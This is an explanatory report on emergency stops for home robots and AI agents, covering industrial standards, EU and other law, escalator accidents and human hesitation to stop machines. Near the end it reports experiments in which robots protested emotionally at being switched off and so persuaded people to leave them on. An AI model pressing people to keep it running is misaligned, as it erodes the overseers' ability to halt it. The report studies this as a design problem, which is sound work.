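# Designing emergency stops that ordinary people can use on home robots and AI agents

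## How an industrial emergency stop works

An emergency stop is a function that lets a person halt a machine with one action to prevent or limit harm. In factories the control is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Designers now need something comparable for household robots and agentic apps, which ordinary people use at home. An agentic app is software in which an AI takes actions for a user, such as sending email or buying goods. The factory emergency stop is the obvious model, and designers who borrow from it need to know how it works and what it depends on.

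The main standard for emergency stops is *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO first issued it in 1996, and the current third edition, from 2015, has been under periodic review since October 2025. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers the electrical side in IEC 60204-1. Standards for particular kinds of machine, such as the ISO 10218 series for industrial robots, take precedence where they differ from the general ones.

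### The emergency stop and other ways of halting a machine

ISO defines an emergency stop as a function meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machine, or damage to work in progress. A person must be able to trigger it with a single action, so the definition excludes halts triggered by the machine's own sensors and shutdowns that take several menu choices.

The stop control is what the person operates, which may be a physical button, a remote, a spoken word, a gesture or an on-screen button. The stop path is everything between that control and the motors or, in an agentic app, the software actions that have to stop. The stop state is the posture, forces and power condition in which the machine ends up. The time to stop runs from the start of the danger to the end of harmful motion or action, including the person's reaction time.

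A normal stop ends ordinary work. The 2025 robot standards treat it as a separate safety function, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. Colour helps people tell the two apart. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says stop buttons that are not emergency stops should preferably be black, grey or white.

A protective stop is a halt that the machine's safety sensors or safety system triggers automatically. *Safety FAQ*, from the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes the typical case: a person breaks the beams of a light curtain or walks into the field of a laser scanner, and the arm stands still under monitoring with its motors powered. When the person leaves, the arm may resume by itself or wait for a manual reset, depending on the installation. European machinery law also separates these functions. CEN's *Robotics* (2025),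 the European edition of the industrial robot standard, matches the law's headings "normal stop", "operational stop" and "emergency stop" to different clauses and places the protective stop under "operational stop".

A pause gives less assurance that the machine will stay still than any of these, because the next start command, from a person or the program, sets it moving again.

Switching off a machine's energy supply does not always stop its motion, and can sometimes start it. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a guide from a German sensor maker, gives the example of a vertical axis held up by compressed air. If the air is shut off and the axis has no brake, it drops under its own weight.

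### What ISO 13850 requires, step by step

ISO requires the stop to be available and operational at all times and in every operating mode, including setup and manual operation, and to override all other functions. The stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire. Some equipment may also have to keep running for safety. A magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece with a magnet, would throw the workpiece if the magnet released while the chuck was spinning at full speed.

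One action starts the stop, and the worker should not have to think about it first. Under ISO's rules, the decision to press the button must not require "the consideration of the resultant effects". This is probably the most demanding clause in the document, because the designer has to make sure in advance that stopping is safe whatever state the machine is in. Hazardous movement must then end in an appropriate manner, without creating new hazards or requiring further intervention. That can mean slowing at a chosen rate, following a fixed shutdown sequence or, on some machines, reversing the motion.

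The button's appearance serves the same aim. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide that quotes the standard, the part that the hand strikes must be red, the background must be yellow as far as practicable, and neither should carry text or symbols. IDEC explains that labels are left out because factory workers may speak different languages, and a worker who cannot read a label may hesitate. IDEC expects even workers who can read the label to act faster on colour alone. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, and it holds only for people who already know what red on yellow means. The previous edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), let manufacturers add a label but prescribed a standard symbol for it. Besides buttons, it allowed wires, ropes, bars, handles and, in specific applications, uncovered foot pedals.

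Accidental presses tempt people to disable the button. The 2015 text, as IDEC quotes it, tells designers to prevent them mainly by placing the button away from busy routes. It allows a protective collar around the button only where nothing else is practicable, and the collar must not make a deliberate press harder.

Once pressed, the button latches, meaning that it stays in the stopped position until a person deliberately releases it. The 2006 edition made mechanical latching compulsory and also required direct opening action, in which pressing the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, so that the stop does not depend on a spring. If the device fails, the stop command has priority over the latch, so a broken button should stop the machine.

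Reset is the deliberate act that ends the stop command. It permits a restart but must never cause one, so restarting the machine takes at least two decisions, one to release the button and another to start. Until someone releases the button, no start command may affect the operations that the stop has halted. IDEC reports that the operating instructions must tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. According to Leuze, if several buttons have been pressed, all of them must be released before the machine may start.

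ISO notes that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, which has its own standard. IDEC suggests that each worker who enters a danger zone should padlock the pressed button and keep the key, so that nobody else can release it. This is a reasonable extra precaution, but relying on it alone to protect the worker would conflict with ISO's note.

Each button also needs a defined area that it stops, which the standard calls its span of control. The default is the whole machine, but ISO permits smaller or overlapping spans where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The designer must set these spans according to what a person at the button can see, hear and smell. The button's position or a pictogram at the button must show users what it will stop, preferably without their having to read anything or know the plant beforehand.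 Leuze complains that the standard never clearly defines what such a marking should look like.

### Stop categories, with one robot arm as the example

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. An arm from Universal Robots uses all of them.

| Stop category | Drive power | Use on the Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | An exceeded safety limit or a fault |
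| 1 | On during a controlled halt, then cut | Emergency stop; also some exceeded limits and faults |
| 2 | On during a controlled halt and afterwards | Protective stop |

Suppose a robot arm is swinging a metal part across a table. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately, so only brakes and friction slow the arm. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm in a controlled way and lose power only once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors also slow the arm in a controlled way, but they stay powered and hold it in place.

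An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. In the 2006 edition of ISO's standard, the machine's risk assessment determines which one, and Leuze describes the same two options for the current edition. Other manufacturers' arms follow the rule. *Emergency Stop*, a page in Doosan Robotics' robot manual, gives the default as category 1, a controlled halt followed by removal of power. A separate Doosan table lists category 2, a halt with the power kept on, only for the protective stop.

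The likely engineering reason is that after a category 2 stop, the arm stays still only because its control system holds it there, and that system may be what has failed when someone presses the emergency stop. Cutting the power, meaning the energy that drives the motors, prevents a software fault or stray command from moving the arm. Leuze points out that mains voltage can remain at the drive's electronics, provided that the movement has safely ended.

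The drawback of this safeguard is that something else must then hold up whatever the motors were supporting. A factory arm can rely on brakes for this.

### How reliable the stop has to be

A stop path can fail, and nobody may notice until someone presses the button. Engineers use the performance levels in ISO 13849-1 to grade how reliably a safety function must work when needed, from a to e, with e the most reliable. The grade covers the equipment from the button to the drives, but not how fast the machine halts or how likely a person is to reach the button in time.

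Emergency stops must meet at least level c. The clause that sets this minimum, which IDEC quotes, also accepts SIL 1, the lowest grade on a parallel IEC scale. Leuze also gives level c as the minimum and adds that a single electrical channel may be enough to meet it. A risk assessment, or the standard for a particular type of machine, can require a higher level.

Robot makers commonly meet a higher level. Universal Robots certifies its emergency stop at level d and builds it with two independent channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the function. This architecture is called "Category 3", which is unrelated to stop categories. Doosan Robotics lists its emergency stop at level e, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and its protective stop at level d, with 1.78 × 10⁻⁷. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the function from working.

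The emergency stop figure works out to one failure in about 35 million hours, or some 4,000 years of continuous running, and the protective stop figure to one in about 640 years. Across 100,000 machines that run around the clock, rates that sound excessively strict for a single machine would still produce roughly 25 emergency stop failures a year and more than 150 protective stop failures. Most of those failures would hurt no one, because nobody would need the function at that moment, but a company that hopes to put a robot in every tenth home should still calculate how many to expect.

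Designers often reach these grades with a safety controller, a separate, simple, certified computer that runs only the safety functions. In a robot with an AI on board, the AI runs on a different computer.

### What the robot standards add

ISO revised *Robotics*, its two-part standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO 10218-1) covers the robot as the manufacturer ships it. Part 2 (ISO 10218-2) covers the finished installation, meaning the robot with its gripper, task and workpieces inside a "cell" surrounded by fences or sensors. Both parts have separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and Part 2 has another on how much of a cell each emergency stop covers. Universal Robots counts fifteen explicitly defined safety functions in the revised Part 1, up from four.

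Robot builders start from the general rule in ISO 13850. As IDEC quotes it, an emergency stop belongs at every operator control station unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and at other places the assessment identifies, such as entrances, exits and loading zones. A hand-operated control should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. ISO 13850 sets no distance between buttons, but standards for other machines do. Leuze cites a standard for packaging machines that limits the walk to a stop to 5 metres, and a draft standard for long straight conveyors that allows 20 metres.

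The robot standards have specific requirements for the teaching pendant, the hand-held unit a worker uses to program and move the robot. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, described the final drafts before publication. Under those drafts, any portable control station that can start motion, including a smartphone or tablet, needs an emergency stop that meets ISO 13850 and a three-position enabling switch. A tablet that only displays data is exempt. Only one control station may be active at a time, so that two people cannot give the robot conflicting orders.

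A pendant that unplugs or works by radio creates a hazard because someone may grab it in an emergency and press a button that is not connected to the machine. ISO 13850, as quoted by IDEC, says that at least one emergency stop must be permanently available on the machine and that the designer must make an inactive button recognisable. For example, the button may light up only when active, a cover may close over it when it is inactive, or the pendant may have a proper storage place.

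The enabling switch is used when a worker teaches a robot a new movement, a situation that a stop button handles badly. The worker stands close to the robot, often with the guards open. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide by the German accident insurers, describes the usual protection for this mode. The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds down both an enabling switch and a motion control. The switch sits under the fingers and has three positions. It lets the robot move only when held halfway, and stops it when released or squeezed fully. Universal Robots explains that the third position is needed because a frightened person may either let go or clench, and both reactions have to stop the arm.

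The worker's reflex triggers the stop, so the worker does not have to decide anything, find a button or even understand what is happening. Sources differ on how many robots need such a switch. The manufacturer Universal Robots writes that the 2025 edition makes it mandatory for all robots. KAN ties the blanket requirement to Class II, which covers any robot above 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force or 250 millimetres per second, and reports much lighter requirements for the small machines below those limits.

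### Why the stop never replaces guards or safe design

ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary protective measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguarding or other safety functions. Robot makers repeat this rule in their manuals. The rule is based on a ranking of protective measures in ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk. Leuze explains that a function a person has to trigger ranks below technical protection and below changes to the machine itself.

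An emergency stop works only after a person has noticed the danger, understood it, decided to act and reached the control, and the machine then needs time to halt. Even at the slow teaching speed of 250 millimetres per second, a robot arm moves a quarter of a metre if the person hesitates for one second. At working speed, it can injure someone before the person's hand has moved. By contrast, rounded edges and weaker motors reduce harm before anything goes wrong, and fences and light curtains work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

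Bystanders also can't always see a hazard coming. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), an edition of the same insurers' guide, lists the hazards that set robots apart from other machines, including unforeseeable changes of speed and position and unexpected starts from a waiting position. It concludes that observation alone is not enough to judge these hazards. Accidents on robots in Germany nonetheless trended downward between 2005 and 2012, while the number of installed systems grew from 126,000 to about 162,000. These figures reflect the combined effect of fences, training, better controls and stop buttons, and other branches of industry improved too, so they don't show how much the emergency stop contributed.

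### What the model takes for granted

The two robot standards are open about whom they serve. In ISO's words, the public "is excluded" from the workplaces in question and the operators "are working adults"; consumer products are outside the scope. People borrow from the industrial rules anyway, and with some official encouragement. The 2015 DGUV guide advised that the industrial requirements may be applied to non-industrial robots as long as no applicable standard exists for them. A designer who does so takes over a set of working conditions along with the button:

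- Factory workers receive training before they go near the machine, whereas a household includes children and visitors whom nobody has instructed.
- An employer can run drills until pressing the button becomes a habit, but few families will ever rehearse stopping a robot or an app.
- Industrial stop controls have known positions, at a control station or beside a door; a home robot wanders from room to room, which may leave a fixed button out of reach and puts a button on its body next to the hazard.
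- Fences and rules restrict access to the people who need it, while in a kitchen anyone may be within reach of the robot, including a toddler who presses the stop for fun.
- A plant has maintenance staff to carry out the periodic tests that ISO's 2006 edition mentions for rarely used stops, and at home a remote with a flat battery may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.
- A bolted-down arm with brakes is safe without power, but a dynamically stable robot, one that needs powered motors to stay upright, as most humanoids do, may fall on the person who pressed the button.

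## What present rules require of home robots and AI agents

No single law or standard sets the stopping requirements for all home robots and AI agents. The rules depend on the product's legal category, and two machines that look similar to a family can fall into different categories. Manufacturers must follow the laws that apply to their products, but standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a retailer makes them a condition of sale. In the European Union, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is also presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers.

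### European machinery law and household appliances

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closest to a general legal duty to fit an emergency stop. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that contains a very similar clause. Machinery must have at least one device that lets people avert a present or imminent danger, and they must be able to recognise it, see it and reach it quickly. The device must end the hazardous process as fast as possible without adding risks. The rules on latching and reset match those of ISO 13850. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation adds, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely.

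The exceptions are much the same as in ISO 13850: hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under the regulation, the second exception applies when a stop would not shorten the stopping time or would not allow the special measures the risk requires. A company whose robot needs power to stand might claim this exception by arguing that a stopped robot falls over. That argument would be weak if the robot could crouch under control before losing power, since that kind of stop does reduce the risk.

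Household appliances are a bigger gap, because the regulation does not cover appliances for domestic use where EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already apply. Those rules require safety in general terms and have no clause on emergency stops. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive classes equipment for washing, cleaning, cooking and similar housekeeping as household appliances, but electric garden equipment as machinery. Machinery law therefore covers a robot lawnmower but not a robot vacuum cleaner.

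A humanoid robot that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher is hard to classify. It mostly does housework, but its weight and reach are closer to an industrial robot's than to a washing machine's. A cautious manufacturer would treat it as machinery, because adding an unnecessary stop button costs far less than recalling robots that lack one.

### The robot lawnmower, which already needs a stop

Robot lawnmowers show that rule-makers can require an emergency stop on a machine whose buyers get no training. IEC 60335-2-107, part of the IEC's safety series for household and similar appliances, requires a manual stop on the mower that overrides the program and halts the blades and wheels. It also requires protective stops, in which sensors shut off the blades when someone lifts or tips the mower. Designers need the current edition, which the IEC sells, for the exact stopping times and the rules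 on the button.

The mower is easy to stop. The designer can cut all power because the mower then stays where it is, holds nothing up, and has no height to fall from. The drawback of its button is that a person has to walk up to the moving machine to press it. That is tolerable with a slow, low machine whose housing covers the blades, but much less so with a robot that swings its arms at head height. The lift and tilt sensors probably protect small children more than the button does, since a toddler who grabs the mower triggers a stop without meaning to.

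### ISO 13482, the main standard for robots around people

For most other robots that work close to people at home, the standard to start with is ISO 13482. The edition in force, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three kinds of machine:

- mobile servant robots, which travel around to handle objects or exchange information
- physical assistant robots, such as powered walking aids and wearable suits
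- person carriers

Its intended users may be of any age or capability. Toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h are out of scope.

Clause 6.2 of ISO 13482 covers stopping. For emergency stops, the standard refers to ISO 13850, which it lists among the documents "indispensable for its application", so the basic rules for emergency stop buttons in factories also apply in the home. Where the two standards differ, ISO 13482 takes precedence, so a designer should read clause 6.2 first and use ISO 13850 for anything that clause doesn't cover.

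The risk assessment requirements differ more from those for factory robots. ISO requires manufacturers to consider people with different levels of knowledge, experience and physical condition, wrong decisions by the robot, and people or pets that jump into its path. In a footnote, ISO tells designers to check whether the standard figures for how fast people approach a machine suit elderly people and children. Designers use those figures to work out how far away a sensor must detect someone for the robot to stop in time.

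The definitions still assume that someone is in charge of the robot. An "operator" is a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, and a "user" is either that operator or the person who benefits from the service. A visiting grandchild may be neither, and would then be only one of the "other exposed persons" whom the robot must not hurt. A stop control that works for anyone in the room lets people do what the definitions assign to the operator, so the designer will have to justify it from the risk assessment.

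BSI, the British standards body, tells consumers that manufacturers who comply with ISO 13482 should clearly mark all switches and controls, but ISO 13850 does not allow text or symbols on the emergency stop button or its yellow background. A label next to the background would satisfy both standards and probably help people who have never seen a factory emergency stop.

### The revision of ISO 13482

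ISO has been working on a second edition for several years. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. The draft extends the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and professional use, removes the clauses on person carriers, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts. It excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. A robot with several uses is covered if any one of those uses is, so a humanoid that vacuums the floor is covered if it also carries the dishes.

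The contents list in ISO's draft has more on stopping than the 2014 edition's did. The clause on robot stopping covers stopping functions and braking. A new clause covers interlocks on starting and restarting, and another covers moving the robot in an emergency, which would matter if a halted robot had pinned someone or blocked a door. The user interface headings include wireless or detachable command devices, several devices controlling one robot, and one device controlling several robots, all of which are issues for a home stop on a remote or phone.

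The draft also has a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, followed by a worked example of determining the required performance level. Two further annexes prepare the standard for official recognition in the EU by matching it to the old machinery directive and the new regulation.

It is unclear whether the new edition of ISO 13482 has been published. In June 2026 ISO listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, with the 2014 edition still current. A catalogue entry for the European version gave a publication date of 22 March 2026, but in April it still listed ISO's text as unpublished. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar notice from the product-testing company Intertek, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", which could mean that the standard has been published or only that Intertek expected it to be published this year. Designers should check ISO's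 catalogue before claiming conformity with either edition. They should design to the new one either way, because a robot now in development will probably reach the market after the new edition is published.

### Why the standard for self-balancing robots stops at the factory gate

ISO has a separate project for dynamically stable robots, which include most humanoids. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged, wheeled and other robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

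The standard will apply only in workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access". It excludes robots in non-industrial settings, giving household robots as an example, and refers to ISO 13482 for their safety requirements. ISO divides its robot standards by who can get near the machine, probably because an employer can keep people out of the area where a robot might fall. A rule that is safe on a fenced site could therefore be dangerous in a home.

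In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation, with at least one international vote left before publication. A company that builds a home humanoid can borrow methods from it but cannot claim that a household product conforms to it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874) is at an even earlier stage, as a working draft. It is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots and may eventually narrow the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

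### The United States and the Figure AI lawsuit

In the United States, no federal rule specifically requires a home robot to have an emergency stop. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against hazardous products, but mostly once they are on sale. UL 3300, a standard for consumer and service robots from the American safety organisation UL, partly fills this gap. It is voluntary, but a retailer or an insurer may insist on it, and Intertek presents it as one of the North American requirements that robot makers should prepare for. A robot that conforms to ISO 13482 does not necessarily conform to UL 3300, so a company that wants to sell in both markets needs to compare the standards' stopping clauses before finalising the hardware.

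Because so much is voluntary, a great deal depends on decisions inside the company. Those decisions might go wrong in the ways alleged in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Figure dismissed Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, in September 2025, days after he made a safety complaint, and he sued in federal court on 21 November for wrongful termination. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan in the same month it closed a funding round the plan had helped to secure.

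The lawsuit has also drawn attention for alleging that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop. Neither Ngo's report nor Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* mentions this allegation, so readers who want to rely on it should check the complaint. Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the allegations in court.

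These are still one side's claims. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (6 December 2026), a profile of Adcock, still mentions the safety lawsuit, and the court's docket would show any ruling or settlement. If the account of the refrigerator door is accurate, a certified stop alone would not have been enough protection, because a robot that can gash steel can injure someone before anyone reaches the button.

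### China's one-click switch turns off emotions

China has started work on mandatory rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine national standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The notice covers plans to write the standards, so designers have no finished clauses to follow yet.

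*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned ethics standard that includes a switch to turn off a robot's emotional mode. News coverage has concentrated on this "one-click off switch", which is easy to mistake for an emergency stop, but a robot in mid-stride would presumably keep walking after someone pressed it. The standard would also bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require the user's agreement before intimate physical contact.

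Any rules on stopping motion are more likely to come from the separate standard on mechanical safety. Stan lists the remaining standards as covering electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and whole-machine management. More will follow under a draft plan that runs to 2028, which Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported in August. A robot sold in China may therefore have two prominent "off" controls, and a frightened person must not be able to confuse them.

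### AI agents and the "stop button" in the EU AI Act

The best-known rule for software is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". The company that supplies the system (the provider) must build this in and explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use. Under Article 26(5), the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must suspend its use in some circumstances. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out in *The Law of Stop* that no public authority has any power over the button.

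Most consumer agents fall outside the clause. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment. An app that answers email and orders groceries normally meets neither condition. A home robot could meet the second, because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of self-learning systems that carry out safety functions. Even then, nobody at home would have a duty to appoint an overseer or suspend the system, because the Act does not count someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer.

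The dates for the high-risk rules are also unsettled. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Designers should check the current consolidated text before planning around these dates.

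The clause's requirement depends mostly on what "safe state" means, but the Act does not define the term. Robot designers can work from the definition in ISO 13482, where a safe state is a condition in which the robot presents no impending hazard. If an AI agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, its designer has to decide what "safe" means without guidance from the law.

### How little other AI law has to say about stopping

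Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven reach a system in operation:

- The EU AI Act does so through the button and the deployer's duty to suspend.
- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse.
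- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, obliges developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities demand the same.

The other four target a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez also found that none of the forty specifies what a safe halt requires or what should happen afterwards.

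The figure of seven out of forty makes the law seem somewhat more limited than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one would reduce the total to 28. Several others are voluntary and so could not contain a binding duty. Perez also leaves out laws on existing activities into which AI has moved, such as vehicle codes, and the forty include no machinery law. A home robot may therefore need an emergency stop under rules outside the survey's scope. No comparable older body of law covers agentic apps, so Perez's finding applies fully to them.

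In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill, has been before the House of Representatives since July 2026. As Perez summarises it, developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October. Even if it passes, it would give these controls to developers and the government, and a person whose agent is buying the wrong thing would still depend on whatever stop the app's designer provided.

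### The rules side by side

| | Industrial robots | Home robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | ISO 10218 and ISO 13850; EU machinery law | ISO 13482; IEC 60335-2-107 for mowers; UL 3300 in North America; EU machinery law, except for household appliances | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
| Duty to provide a stop | Yes, unless it would not reduce the risk | Yes for mowers; for others it depends on the legal category and the risk assessment | Only for high-risk systems; most consumer apps fall outside |
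| Who stops it | Trained adults | A designated operator under ISO 13482, although users may be of any age or ability | Overseers whom the deploying organisation assigns |
| What the stop must achieve | Hazardous motion ends, then the drives lose power | Blades and wheels halt on a mower; ISO 13482 draws on ISO 13850 for other robots | A halt in a "safe state", which the Act leaves undefined |
| Machines that fall without power | ISO 25785-1, a committee draft in June 2026 | Outside ISO 25785-1, which points to ISO 13482 | Not applicable |
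| Changes under way | EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | The same regulation; second edition of ISO 13482; nine planned Chinese standards for humanoids | Possible delay of the EU's high-risk rules; AI Kill Switch Act bill |

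## How untrained people try to stop a machine

Laws and standards can oblige a manufacturer to fit a stop control, but somebody still has to use it, and quickly. Factories prepare workers for that moment with training and drills. At home, a person who has had neither must get through six steps:

1. notice the danger
2. think that a stop exists
3. feel entitled to use it
4. find it
5. operate it correctly
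6. see that it worked

Each step depends on the one before, so a single failure usually spoils the attempt. Suppose nine people in ten manage each step, given that they managed the previous one. Only 53 per cent would then complete all six (0.9 to the sixth power), and perfecting a single step would raise that to 59 per cent. A design team that improves the button may therefore gain very little if most visitors don't know it exists.

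The best-documented failures involve escalators and cars, which untrained people have used for decades. We can only infer that people would fail in similar ways with home robots, and this inference is more reliable for some steps in stopping a machine than for others.

### Riders who pulled at a trapped man but left the button alone

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in Davis station, near Boston. The escalator pulled in his clothing, tightening his shirt around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about twelve people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes later. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

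Anyone at the station could have stopped the escalator described in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The article quotes a reminder from the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs the station, that each escalator has a red button labelled "STOP" at the top and another at the bottom.

Surveillance video narrows down the explanations, though it cannot show what the riders believed. Perez notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly and then moved on, so they had noticed that something was wrong and were willing to touch a stranger to help him. Their attempt probably failed because they did not think of using a stop or did not feel allowed to. Other riders may have failed at the first step and thought he was drunk or asleep.

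Hoodline's *MBTA Chief Reacts After Davis Square Escalator Death* (2026) points to the bystander effect, in which people are unsure whether they are seeing an emergency and assume someone else will deal with it. This is probably only part of the explanation. In a study of CCTV footage by Philpot and colleagues (2020), cited by Perez, at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognise than an entrapment, so the finding mainly suggests that people help strangers once they understand what is happening.

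Five months later, the same escalator caught a second rider. Axios (2026) reports that the woman went to hospital, and WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reports that she had hurt her hand. This time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes, and the MBTA says it was the person just ahead of her. Between the two accidents, the MBTA had run a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and local news had covered the first accident widely. One accident before the publicity and one after are too few to prove that it worked, especially since the second rider had someone right in front of her. But the second accident shows that an untrained person can complete every step of stopping the machine without any change to the hardware.

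Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalators' stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Manufacturers of home robots face the same choice, because making the stop obvious to every guest also makes it obvious to bored children, who may press it for fun.

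Riders in Washington still seem to leave the job to staff. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave (B04) Escalator Inspection* (2026), from the city's rail safety commission, describes video of two falls on the same escalator in May 2026. After the first fall, the station manager took about 57 seconds to stop the escalator. After the second, a security guard who happened to be at the bottom stopped it within about a minute. The inspectors found clear safety pictographs on the escalators. They do not record how many other riders were close enough to act, so the two cases are weak evidence of reluctance, but they show how much the delay depends on where the responsible person is standing. The station manager told the inspectors that the camera feed is visible only from inside the booth.

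The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) asks riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator. Few people will do that every time, and a dinner guest is even less likely to look for the emergency stop on the host's robot.

### Whether people feel allowed to stop it

A person who knows about the button may still feel that pressing it is somebody else's decision. Perez notes that Transport for London forbids passengers to stop an escalator except in an emergency, and can have them fined for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The rule deters pranks, but it also leaves a nervous passenger wondering what counts as reasonable, which is the kind of deliberation that ISO 13850 is meant to spare factory workers.

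Even people with clear authority and long training may not act. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is much too fast. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez, they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings presumably turn out fine, which may be why the habit persists. Similarly, a family that has watched its robot wobble and recover many times will probably wait the next time too.

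At home, a babysitter or grandparent may also hesitate to stop an expensive machine for fear of damaging someone else's property. Software can go further and prevent people without permission from stopping it. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child can see the smoke but has no permission to stop the agent, and the oven has no emergency stop button.

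### Sympathy for the machine

People tend to treat robots, unlike escalators, as if they were alive, which adds another difficulty to stopping them. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises several experiments on switching robots off. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found that people hesitated more before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot than one that was less so. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) found that when a robot protested emotionally at being switched off, people tended to see it as more human and to leave it on. In a study by Őrsi and colleagues (2024), people who liked robots were more likely than people who disliked them to leave a robot on when it asked them to.

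The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a designer would need to consult the original experiments to learn how many people a plea would deter.

Oberlender and Erel's experiment tested how people perceive a robot's shutdown. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned towards them, nodded and appeared to follow their work. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off "to prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors lost power at once, the way robots usually shut down. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly in on itself.

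After the ordinary power cut, 17 of the 20 students described the arm in negative terms such as "dead" or "dying". After the slow fold, 3 of 20 did, and most of the rest said something like "going to sleep". This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 19.6, p < 0.001). Students who saw the fold also rated the arm as more likeable and more intelligent. The researchers expect a stronger effect with humanoids than with this bare mechanical arm, but they have not tested that.

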